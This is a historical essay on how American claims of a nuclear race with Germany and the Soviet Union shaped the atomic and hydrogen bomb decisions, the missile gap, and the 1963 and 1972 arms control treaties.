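Three times between 1939 and 1961, American leaders expanded the country's nuclear effort because they believed a rival was ahead or soon would be. Germany, the first rival, was nowhere near an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union was working on a hydrogen bomb when President Harry Truman decided to develop one in 1950. By 1961 it had missiles that could reach the United States, but only a small fraction of the number American intelligence had forecast. Race appeals succeeded each time, so their success cannot have depended much on their accuracy.

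### The German bomb

German chemists were the first to split the uranium atom, in 1938, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists when war broke out. Leo Szilard, Enrico Fermi and other European physicists in America were extremely worried. According to the Nuclear Museum, many people thought Germany might have a lead of up to two years.

This fear peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory at the University of Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German effort. He reasonably assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own, but his laboratory would also grow if the government heeded his warning. That summer, the United States began moving from research to building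 bombs. At about the same time, the German authorities decided that a bomb would take too much effort and stopped giving it priority.

Historians still disagree about what the Germans were trying to do. Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, argues that they had a real weapons programme and that its scientists knew what they were doing. But the programme stayed small, and the Allies were wrong to think it was close to success.

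By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb project was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American-led bomb programme, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while there was a definite possibility that it was wrong. By June, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was describing the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense. The clearest evidence came in November, eight months before the first American test, when the Alsos mission, a team of Allied officers and scientists who followed the advancing armies, examined German papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific leader, later called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind in reactor research, as quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French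 government arsenal, September 1944*.

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, to seek international control of atomic weapons. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior scientific administrators, recommended it to Stimson that September. Roosevelt and Churchill did not take up the idea, so a scientist who wanted restraint could do little except leave. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined to give the Allies a deterrent against a German bomb. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, and almost nobody followed him. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, he recalled why others had stayed. Most often they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with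 Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers, and the majority, in his view, had no moral qualms. He could not argue with them because security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. The officers had compiled a file that falsely accused him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets, and they kept the ban in place even though they conceded that the file was worthless.

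Fear of Germany explains why the project began. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that a "false fear" of what Hitler might be doing had spurred Roosevelt's decision to build the bomb. That fear had gone by the end of 1944, but the work had not slowed. By then the United States could use the bomb against Japan, and perhaps also had the Soviet Union in mind. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat admitted that he could not vouch for the exact words.

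Groves's caution was understandable, because spies who found no bomb project could not prove that none existed, and a mistake could have led to the destruction of London. But the same reasoning would have justified carrying on, whatever the spies reported, until Allied troops had occupied all of Germany.

### The 1946 plan for international control

The first proposal to limit nuclear weapons after the war was very far-reaching. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal, a senior public official, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for a bomb. Inspectors alone would have struggled to tell a peaceful plant from a military one. If only the authority could run such plants, finding any national plant would prove cheating. J. Robert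 Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, and the physicist Isidor Rabi were in effect the originators of the scheme, according to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, a 1975 article by Herbert York, a physicist who had run an American weapons laboratory.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet government, which was hurrying to build its own bomb, wanted countries to ban the weapons and destroy their stocks first, then settle the controls. Each side's plan left the other exposed during the transition. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to open their country and stop their programme while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone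 could check on the Soviets.

The General Assembly later approved a control scheme along American lines, but the Soviet Union continued to refuse it. Distrust between the two governments is enough to explain this failure, even without race appeals. The plan still mattered three years later because Americans who favoured controls had by then committed themselves to strict inspection, and anything less looked like weakness.

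### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which York points out was four years and six weeks after the first American test. At the end of the war, most American atomic scientists had expected the Soviets to take four or five years, but most officials and members of Congress were still astonished. Some of them wanted to respond by building the "super", or hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic bomb would set off a far larger reaction by fusing forms of hydrogen. Its designers expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for an effort comparable to the wartime project, if necessary, as "the way to stay ahead".

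The commission consulted its scientific advisers, whom Oppenheimer chaired. Eight of the nine met on 29 and 30 October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, even though it thought a concerted programme had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. Its members still supported other work on nuclear weapons. In the same report they asked for more bomb material, more atomic weapons for battlefield use, and research on using small fusion reactions to boost fission bombs.

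They disagreed about the terms for renouncing the super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment. They feared that the super could become "a weapon of genocide", and hoped that the United States would set an example for limiting war by not building it. They granted that the Soviets might build one anyway, but argued that an American super would not deter them from doing so. They also argued that if the Soviets used theirs, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs.

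Fermi and Rabi, in the minority, condemned the weapon in stronger moral terms but made renunciation conditional. They wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought other countries would very probably detect a test even without inspectors, and the committee had already explained that nobody could be sure a design worked without testing it. Unlike the majority, who proposed restraint whatever the Soviets did, they proposed a mutual limit, with test detection to warn of cheating and the atomic stockpile as insurance. It would have required both countries to forgo a weapon they went on to build.

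The commissioners split three to two in the memorandum that Lilienthal sent to Truman that November (Lilienthal, 1949, *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman*). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed developing the super. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about controls on weapons of mass destruction, and to develop the weapon if that failed. All five accepted that the Soviets could probably build a super about as fast as the United States could, and that American monitors would probably detect the first Soviet test. Smyth added that the Soviet atomic bomb had made the Baruch plan outdated and that new negotiations should be tried.

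Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, made the best argument against the majority. He warned that if the United States alone renounced the super, the Soviets could very easily become the only country to have it. He doubted that they would believe an American promise, and thought that if the United States changed its mind during a crisis, they might see this as a sign of hostile intent. He also thought moral appeals would be wasted on "a government of atheists".

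In *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee, made the fullest race appeal of the debate. He found a real inconsistency in the scientists' case against the hydrogen bomb, or "super", and asked why they objected to it alone if atomic bombs could do the same job. One super that destroyed 1,000 square miles would do the work of about 143 atomic bombs. He recalled that intelligence had missed the date of the first Soviet bomb by three years, and warned that Stalin might have a super within three years or less. He thought catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviets got it first.

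McMahon supported international control, but only with strict inspection, which Moscow had been refusing since 1946. He wanted Truman to address the United Nations and use the horror of the super to press Moscow into accepting such control. He rejected the Fermi and Rabi proposal as a "mere paper pledge" that would abandon the position America had taken for three years. He had also heard that distant instruments might not pick up traces of the fusion fuel. He was probably too pessimistic about detection, since York was confident that the United States would have recognised at once that a Soviet test in 1953 was partly thermonuclear.

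Truman never considered the paper pledge. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military advisers, told him that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets alone to have the weapon, and this persuaded him before his special committee reported. On 31 January 1950 its three members, Acheson (by now secretary of state), Lilienthal and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, brought him their recommendation in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. According to an aide to Acheson, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), he promised to continue the work only until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

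Bundy defends Truman's answer to the question his advisers put to him. A president who renounced the super alone and then saw the Soviets test one would have suffered enormous political damage, and neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons to expect Stalin to follow an American example. But Bundy thinks it was the wrong question. The United States could have proposed that neither country test a thermonuclear device, and checked compliance with the methods that had just detected the Soviet atomic bomb. The ban on atmospheric tests agreed in 1963 operated without inspections. There is no sign that anyone proposed a thermonuclear test ban to Truman. Like Nicholson's railway memorandum, his question about the Russians left out the possibility that neither side would build.

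Nobody filled the gap partly because Truman insisted on secrecy, which kept the debate from the public and left the lobbying to the hydrogen bomb's enthusiasts. Politicians were already asking who had "lost" China to the communists, and Truman had more critics on the right than on the left. The ambitious plan of 1946, which had failed, also made a modest one harder to suggest. Oppenheimer warned the diplomat George Kennan that any plan less binding than the existing American proposal would cause too much argument inside the government to win approval in time.

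### Would the Soviets have held back?

Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb began before Truman's decision. In October 1945 Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, wanted a Soviet physicist to ask Bohr about it. By June 1948 the physicist Igor Tamm had orders to help study whether such a bomb was feasible. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* lists Andrei Sakharov among the students who joined him.

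*Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996) reports that within four days of Truman's directive, the committee in charge of the Soviet project discussed how to speed up work on its own device, the RDS-6, and that the government ordered its design and construction on 26 February 1950. The timing suggests that Truman's announcement sped up the Soviet work but doesn't prove it, because the Soviets had just succeeded with their first atomic bomb and had good reason to move on to the next weapon anyway. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have taken American restraint for either a trick or a sign of weakness.

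This is strong evidence against the majority's hope of leading by example. It is weaker evidence that a mutual test ban would have failed, since no American proposed one to Stalin and a ban would not have required him to admit inspectors. Stalin might well have refused that too. But the United States would have risked very little by offering one, because theoretical work could have continued during the talks.

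York worked out what the United States would have risked by holding back if the Soviets had not. In the real world, the Americans exploded a ten-megaton device, about 1,000 times as powerful as the first atomic bombs, in November 1952. The Soviets tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, but it was probably smaller than the largest American bomb that used no fusion at all. They did not test a true superbomb until November 1955. York then imagined two worlds in which only the Americans had abstained:

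- In the worst plausible one, the Soviets still test a superbomb in November 1955. The 1953 test has already provoked a crash programme in the United States, which produces an American superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956.
- In the more probable one, the Soviets have no American success to spur them on and no American fallout to analyse. They take until 1957 or 1958, and the Americans get there first.

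York argued that in both scenarios the American stockpile would have kept the country safe in the meantime. He wrote before the Soviet archives opened, and his second scenario depends on a guess about how much the American test helped Soviet designers. The first scenario doesn't need that guess, and is enough to rebut Strauss's later claim that America would not have had time to catch up. York put the chance of avoiding the weapon altogether at much less than even.

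Both sides in 1949 misjudged how long the Soviets would take to build a hydrogen bomb. McMahon gave Stalin three years or less, but it took six. The majority of the scientific advisers thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would succeed within a decade. The main race claim, that the Soviets could build the bomb and would probably try, was true. It gave Truman a good reason to reject renunciation on the majority's terms, but no reason to ignore the minority's proposal. The belief that any delay might be fatal defeated that proposal, and York's dates suggest that this belief was wrong.

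### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched the first two satellites soon afterwards. American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might already be a "crash" programme. In an internal history, the CIA (1975) dated the "missile gap" controversy from this estimate and attributed the dispute to a huge gap in information, which spies, intercepted signals and photographs closed only in late 1961.

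Until then each agency had its own forecast. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memorandum from that May, lists the 1960 forecasts. The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains the revised estimate from September 1961 and the Air Force's dissent.

| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
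|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The CIA's forecast for 1961 was therefore six to fifteen times too high, and the Air Force's eight to twenty times. The figure of 10 to 25 was itself an estimate, and its lower end allowed for only a token salvo from a few launchers. The new forecast for 1963 was much more accurate, since a later estimate held by the Office of the Historian put the number of working launchers that October at 105 to 120.

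American analysts now concluded that Moscow had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of its cumbersome first ICBMs while it developed a better model. They still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable over the next few years. Soviet propaganda had meanwhile "assiduously cultivated an image" of great ICBM strength. The Soviet Union was still dangerous, with 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of America's allies in Europe.

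Scholars call this kind of error threat inflation, which means presenting a rival as more dangerous than the evidence warrants, whether honestly or not. The order of the 1960 forecasts fits the interests of those who made them. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave the highest numbers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Self-interest can't fully explain the forecasts, because the CIA had no missiles to buy and its forecast was three times the Army and Navy's. Analysts also remembered that the Soviet bomb had surprised them in 1949, and they had more to fear from another underestimate than from an overestimate, especially when the Soviets were boasting.

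Politicians gained as well. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap in 1960, although the CIA's director had briefed him that July on how far the estimates differed, according to Military Wiki. He may have believed the higher estimates, as some well-informed people did. President Dwight Eisenhower had spy-plane photographs suggesting there was no gap but would not reveal them. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, his reassurances were not believed.

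The claim of a missile gap defeated Eisenhower's restraint on spending; no treaty to limit missiles was close to agreement. The American missile programme was already under way and had a sound purpose, since missiles in protected silos could survive a surprise attack that would destroy bombers on the ground. But the claim made it easier to win support for a larger and faster build-up, which continued after the gap was found not to exist, much as the Manhattan Project had continued after the German threat ended. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in February 1961 that there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs, and the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The analysts who corrected the error that September expected the number of protected American missile sites to influence how many missiles the Soviets would want, so the American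 build-up gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more.

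## Nuclear and space treaties, 1963 to 1972: agreements sold as national advantage

The United States and the Soviet Union kept competing after the missile gap closed, but over the next eleven years they also accepted limits. They signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, treaties on outer space and on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1967 and 1968, and two agreements on missiles and missile defences in 1972. American leaders often appealed to the competition to defend these limits, telling senators that the country would stay ahead under them. This helped win votes, but senators usually gave them in return for weapons programmes that the treaties did not cover.

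### Why the test ban left out underground tests

Public fear of radioactive fallout started the campaign for a test ban. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. President Eisenhower was interested in halting tests, partly because it would improve America's image. At this stage, Lewis Strauss, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials used the arms race to argue against any ban, saying the country needed tests to keep its lead.

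The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban on all tests. That summer, scientists from East and West had met in Geneva and designed a network of 170 control posts. They expected it to detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Telling an underground explosion from an earthquake was harder than detecting it, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

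A few months later, the US Air Force office that monitored foreign tests reported that the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic. It estimated that small Soviet earthquakes were much more common than they had assumed, which would mean more false alarms and more inspections. The Soviets rightly challenged the estimate, which was far too high. As with the missile forecasts, the secrecy of the work kept the error hidden. Several years passed before a review found it, and until then it made an agreement look more dangerous than it was.

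In the early 1960s American officials usually asked for 20 inspections a year. They came to regard 8 to 10 as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider 6 or even 5. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered 2 or 3. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspectors would work and what they were for. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get observers into a closed society. Khrushchev suspected the West of wanting to send spies. His government had spent years exaggerating its missile strength, and he later wrote that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position".

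A comprehensive ban also faced opposition in Washington. That April, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) told McNamara that the United States could stay superior in every kind of nuclear weapon only by testing "in all environments". They opposed the draft treaty then on offer because the Soviets could cheat with small underground explosions. Conservative Republicans in the Senate had been demanding an ironclad inspection system since Eisenhower's time. Even if Khrushchev had agreed to six inspections, the Senate might well have rejected the treaty.

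A ban that allowed underground tests avoided both problems. Western governments had proposed versions of it since 1959, but Khrushchev would not accept one by itself and at one point suggested adding a five-year halt to underground tests. Kennedy refused in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* because he did not want to give the Senate a treaty that would lapse if the talks on underground tests failed. In June 1963, Kennedy declared that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric testing, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Fermi and Rabi had wanted a similar conditional pledge on the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Khrushchev proposed a limited ban on 2 July, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text on 25 July.

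The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Kennedy (1963) explained in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that it covered only tests that "we ourselves can police", so it needed no inspectors. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer of two or three inspections once both sides had signed, according to a history of the US disarmament agency held by the LBJ Library (2025).

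### How Kennedy won the Senate's approval

Kennedy had to win over the Joint Chiefs first, since their opposition would have doomed the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) called a limited ban "militarily disadvantageous" and said only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify it. The Chiefs supported the ban less than four weeks later.

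Their opinion of the weapons had barely changed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* still put the Soviets ahead in very large bombs, a lead that the United States could not overcome under the treaty. The Soviets, by contrast, could probably catch up in small battlefield weapons by testing underground. But the Chiefs now gave great weight to the political benefits. The treaty might slow the spread of nuclear weapons and deepen the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China, and a further division of "our enemy" would make up for some lost technology. They also asked for four safeguards:

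1. a comprehensive and "aggressive" programme of underground tests;
2. modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
3. the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly;
4. better ways to detect violations and to follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Better detection would help enforce the ban. The other demands were meant to keep American weapons development going whether or not the treaty lasted.

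Kennedy (1963), in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, assured senators that the treaty "does not halt American nuclear progress" and pointed out that the United States had more experience of underground testing than any other country. By the end of 1962, the Americans had carried out 89 underground tests and the Soviets two, according to yearly figures in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*.

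Time's *The Atomic Arsenal* reported at length on McNamara's testimony about American strength. He told the senators that the country had tens of thousands of warheads and that its lead in ballistic missiles would grow until at least 1966. He admitted that the Soviets were ahead in the largest bombs, but argued that several smaller ones would do more damage. He called the treaty "a product of Western strength" and said further agreements would depend on keeping that strength. His main claim, that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union, was true. The Joint Chiefs also thought the country "clearly ahead" in its ability to fight a strategic nuclear war.

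Opponents of the treaty also appealed to the race, and hardly anyone in the debate questioned that America should lead. Time reported that General Power of the Air Force doubted whether the United States could or would keep its superiority if it ratified the treaty. The physicist Edward Teller warned that the ban would hold back American missile defences, where he believed the Soviets were ahead.

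Some senators wanted the safeguards in writing. The Democrat and Chronicle (1963) reported in August that a subcommittee of the Armed Services Committee was demanding a detailed plan for carrying them out. In September, Kennedy's *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963) gave "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" on underground tests, laboratories, readiness and detection. The Senate defeated the reservations proposed by treaty sceptics, according to the FAS's *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), and approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more than it needed.

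The Soviet government was making much the same argument to its own critics. In a Senate debate preserved in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Senator William Fulbright read out Moscow's reply to Chinese attacks on the treaty. The Soviet government pointed out that it could still test underground, enlarge its stockpile and use its weapons if attacked. Each government could hear the other promising to continue the arms race, and both ratified the treaty anyway. Negotiating at Putnam's two tables, the domestic and the international, caused less trouble than one might expect, probably because the treaty left both sides free to do what they were promising at home.

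### Testing before and after the ban

The Acronym Institute's figures allow a comparison of the decade up to the end of 1963 with the decade after it.

| Tests | US, 1954–63 | US, 1964–73 | Soviet Union, 1954–63 | Soviet Union, 1964–73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric or underwater | 173 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Underground | 131 | 389 | 2 | 174 |
| Total | 304 | 389 | 213 | 174 |

From the decade before the 1963 test ban treaty to the decade after it, the number of American nuclear tests rose by 28 percent and the number of Soviet tests fell by 18 percent. The earlier totals are lower than they would otherwise have been because neither country tested for nearly three years. Both countries tested less each year after the treaty than in 1962, when the United States held 96 tests and the Soviet Union 79, but that year they were catching up after the pause. About two thirds of each country's nuclear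 tests took place after 1963.

The treaty's depth depends on whether one measures fallout or weapons development. The Soviet Union exploded 78 bombs in the atmosphere in 1962 and none after that, which greatly benefited public health. Burr and Montford cite a tentative official US finding from 2001 that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. But Kennedy had promised that the treaty would "radically" limit testing, and the United States tested more over the following decade than it had before. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground tests routine and so helped both countries develop new weapons.

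The United States and the Soviet Union both kept the treaty's central rule, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* notes that many underground tests leaked radioactive material. The treaty allowed such tests only if the fallout stayed inside the testing country. Washington complained about Soviet leaks, but these look more like accidents than attempts to cheat. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

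Governments agreed on a comprehensive test ban only in 1996, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, with 48 of the 67 votes it needed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Some opponents again doubted that anyone could verify the ban, even though the main rival was gone. Yet the United States, without ratifying the treaty, had held no nuclear test since 1992, according to an Arms Control Association tally reviewed in October 2025.

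### Cuba, China and the timing of the treaty

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 may also explain the test ban. The two countries had come close to nuclear war, which may have frightened their leaders into an agreement. Khrushchev dropped his total opposition to inspections that December, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Kennedy's reply, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), said that perhaps only the people who controlled these weapons fully realised the devastation they would cause. In the game described earlier, a scare like this raises both sides' estimate of the risk of catastrophe and makes restraint more attractive.

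The Cuban missile crisis probably explains much of the timing of the 1963 test ban, but it explains less about the terms, which the West had been offering since 1959. Negotiations also stalled again in early 1963, only months after the crisis. Crises don't reliably bring rivals together. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, ending hopes of a test ban at that month's Paris summit, and the halt in testing collapsed in 1961 during a confrontation over Berlin.

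Other things had changed by 1963. Fulbright thought the tests of 1961 and 1962 had persuaded Soviet scientists that they were roughly level with the Americans in many important areas, so Moscow had less to lose by stopping. He also mentioned the cost of the arms race and the Soviet quarrel with China. Kennedy was also worried about China, which was close to building a bomb. His advisers hoped a treaty would isolate Beijing. Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

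The crisis may also have made the race appeal more believable. Kennedy had forced Khrushchev to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba, which made him harder to accuse of weakness. In his July address, he presented the treaty partly as a product of American resolve there and in Berlin. Fear of war and national pride could therefore both build support for the treaty, and nobody can separate their effects on the Senate vote.

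### Space and the spread of nuclear weapons

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, military bases on the Moon and national claims to territory in space. Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* credits the space race with ultimately leading to this agreement. The race made the subject urgent, and the ban on claiming the Moon meant the loser had less to lose. But neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had much use for what it gave up. Bombs in orbit would have been costlier and less accurate than missiles on the ground, and the treaty did not restrict missiles that only pass through space. The US Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to none, and the race to the Moon continued at full speed. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile that could travel partway around the Earth in orbit before dropping its warhead. American officials accepted that this did not break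 the treaty because the weapon would not complete a full orbit.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, while all other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections. Kennedy had feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and the Soviets worried above all about West Germany getting the bomb. Both superpowers therefore gained from a treaty that mainly limited other countries, and they wrote much of it together during their own arms race. In return, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but with no deadline, and the two largest arsenals continued to grow. Most countries have kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

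### The missile agreements of 1972

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed in Moscow in May 1972 to limit their countries' main weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites, later reduced to one, for shooting down incoming missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A separate interim agreement, the freeze on missile launchers that Downs and colleagues examined, was to last five years.

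If one side could stop most of the other's missiles, the other would build more of them, and in a crisis both might be tempted to strike first. By agreeing to a ban on defensive weapons, the two governments accepted that they could not protect their own people and removed one reason for a larger build-up. Teller had feared a Soviet lead in missile defense in 1963. Nixon's officials had used the rivalry in this field to get money for an American system, telling Congress that it would be a bargaining chip in the talks.

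Missile defence was expensive and might not have worked, so it is hard to judge how much the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty made either side give up. In 1963 McNamara had already doubted that even an improved system would be worth the trouble, and the Americans closed their only site in 1976, within months of completing it. The treaty became more of a constraint later. President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 because he wanted to build defences that it prohibited, to counter the danger from smaller states such as North Korea rather than to race Russia.

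Satellites made verification possible. Missile silos and large radars take years to build and are visible from above, so each side could count the other's without sending inspectors. The 1972 agreements protected this method, which diplomats called "national technical means", by barring each country from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding weapons from them. As in 1963, the negotiators chose limits that each side could check from outside. They counted launchers because a satellite cannot see how many warheads are inside a missile.

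This left out multiple warheads, which let one missile hit several targets. The United States was ahead and began deploying such missiles in 1970, while the Soviets did not test theirs until 1973. Both governments proposed restrictions during the talks, but on terms the other was bound to refuse. The Americans wanted on-site inspection, and the Soviets wanted to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let them catch up.

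The Americans' lead in multiple warheads lasted only a few years. Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more warheads, and by the late 1970s American hawks were warning that Soviet missiles could destroy America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads during the decade. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the negotiations as Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences. An American leader thinking purely of national advantage would have had good reason to give up multiple warheads in 1970, if the Soviets had been willing to do the same.

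In Congress, the appeal to the arms race concerned a different imbalance, the number of land-based missiles. The interim agreement allowed the Soviets about 1,600 and the Americans 1,054. Senator Henry Jackson thought this unacceptable, although the United States had more bombers and led in multiple warheads. His amendment, which the Senate adopted by 56 to 35, asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union. Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, agreed on equal ceilings with Brezhnev in 1974, but they were so high that the United States could have added launchers. Equal ceilings were easy to defend at home and did not require either side to cut very much.

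### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The two countries created a commission to handle complaints about compliance, and for some years it worked fairly well. For example, when the Soviets objected that shelters over American missile silos were blocking their satellites' view, the Americans made the shelters smaller.

In 1983, American satellites photographed the most serious violation, a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country and face outwards, because one deep inland could help to guide interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the border and faced across Soviet territory. Moscow claimed that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it broke the treaty, and the government agreed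 to take down the radar, which had never gone into operation.

The planners seem to have chosen the site mainly because building farther north would have cost more. Even so, they knowingly broke a treaty with their main rival and lied about it for years. Verification worked in that the Americans found the radar before anyone could use it, but they could not force the Soviets to remove it with satellite pictures alone. Getting them to do so took six years and a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West.

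### What ratification cost

The safeguards of 1963 were an early example of a wider pattern. *The Ratification Premium* explains why presidents so often have to compensate sceptics, using a model in which a politician's satisfaction is

*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *f*).

Here *m* is the share of national resources spent on the military and *f* is the rival's share. The first part of the formula is what remains for everything else, and the second is the country's influence abroad, which depends on its military effort relative to the rival's. Hawks care more about this influence, so they have a higher *g*.

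Suppose that both countries spend 20 percent and sign a treaty to spend 10 percent. If both keep it, their relative strength stays the same and everyone gains 0.1. If the rival cheats and stays at 20 percent, the home country's share of influence falls from a half to a third. A politician who values influence at *g* then gains 0.1 from lower spending but loses *g*/6, so a dove with *g* below 0.6 would sign even when expecting the rival to cheat. Other legislators know this, so a dovish president can't reassure them that a treaty is safe. They look to well-informed hawks, whose support is more convincing because they would lose more if the rival cheated. The hawks can then ask for something in return, and if they are hawkish enough, their endorsement remains credible even when everyone knows what they received for it.

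*The Ratification Premium* finds that Nixon had no trouble in 1972, whereas the Democratic presidents Jimmy Carter and Barack Obama had to offer large concessions. Obama won approval for the New START treaty in 2010 by agreeing to a major modernisation of nuclear weapons. But the comparison leaves out any concessions presidents made to the Joint Chiefs, which were the most important ones in 1963. It also understates the concessions behind Nixon's success. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told Congress that his support for the 1972 agreements depended on money for new submarines and bombers.

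These concessions support the view that appeals to the arms race made ratification possible. The Joint Chiefs' change of mind in 1963 is the best evidence, although the test ban was also popular with the public and passed with votes to spare. The same concessions weakened the agreements, because governments built more of whatever the treaties allowed. But appeals to the arms race were not the only reason limits were missing. In 1963 Khrushchev refused to accept more than three inspections, which would probably have kept underground tests out of the treaty even if every senator had wanted a complete ban, and the realistic alternative was no treaty at all. The case against the race mentality is stronger for 1972, when the wish to keep a temporary lead helped prevent a limit on multiple warheads that might have made both countries safer.

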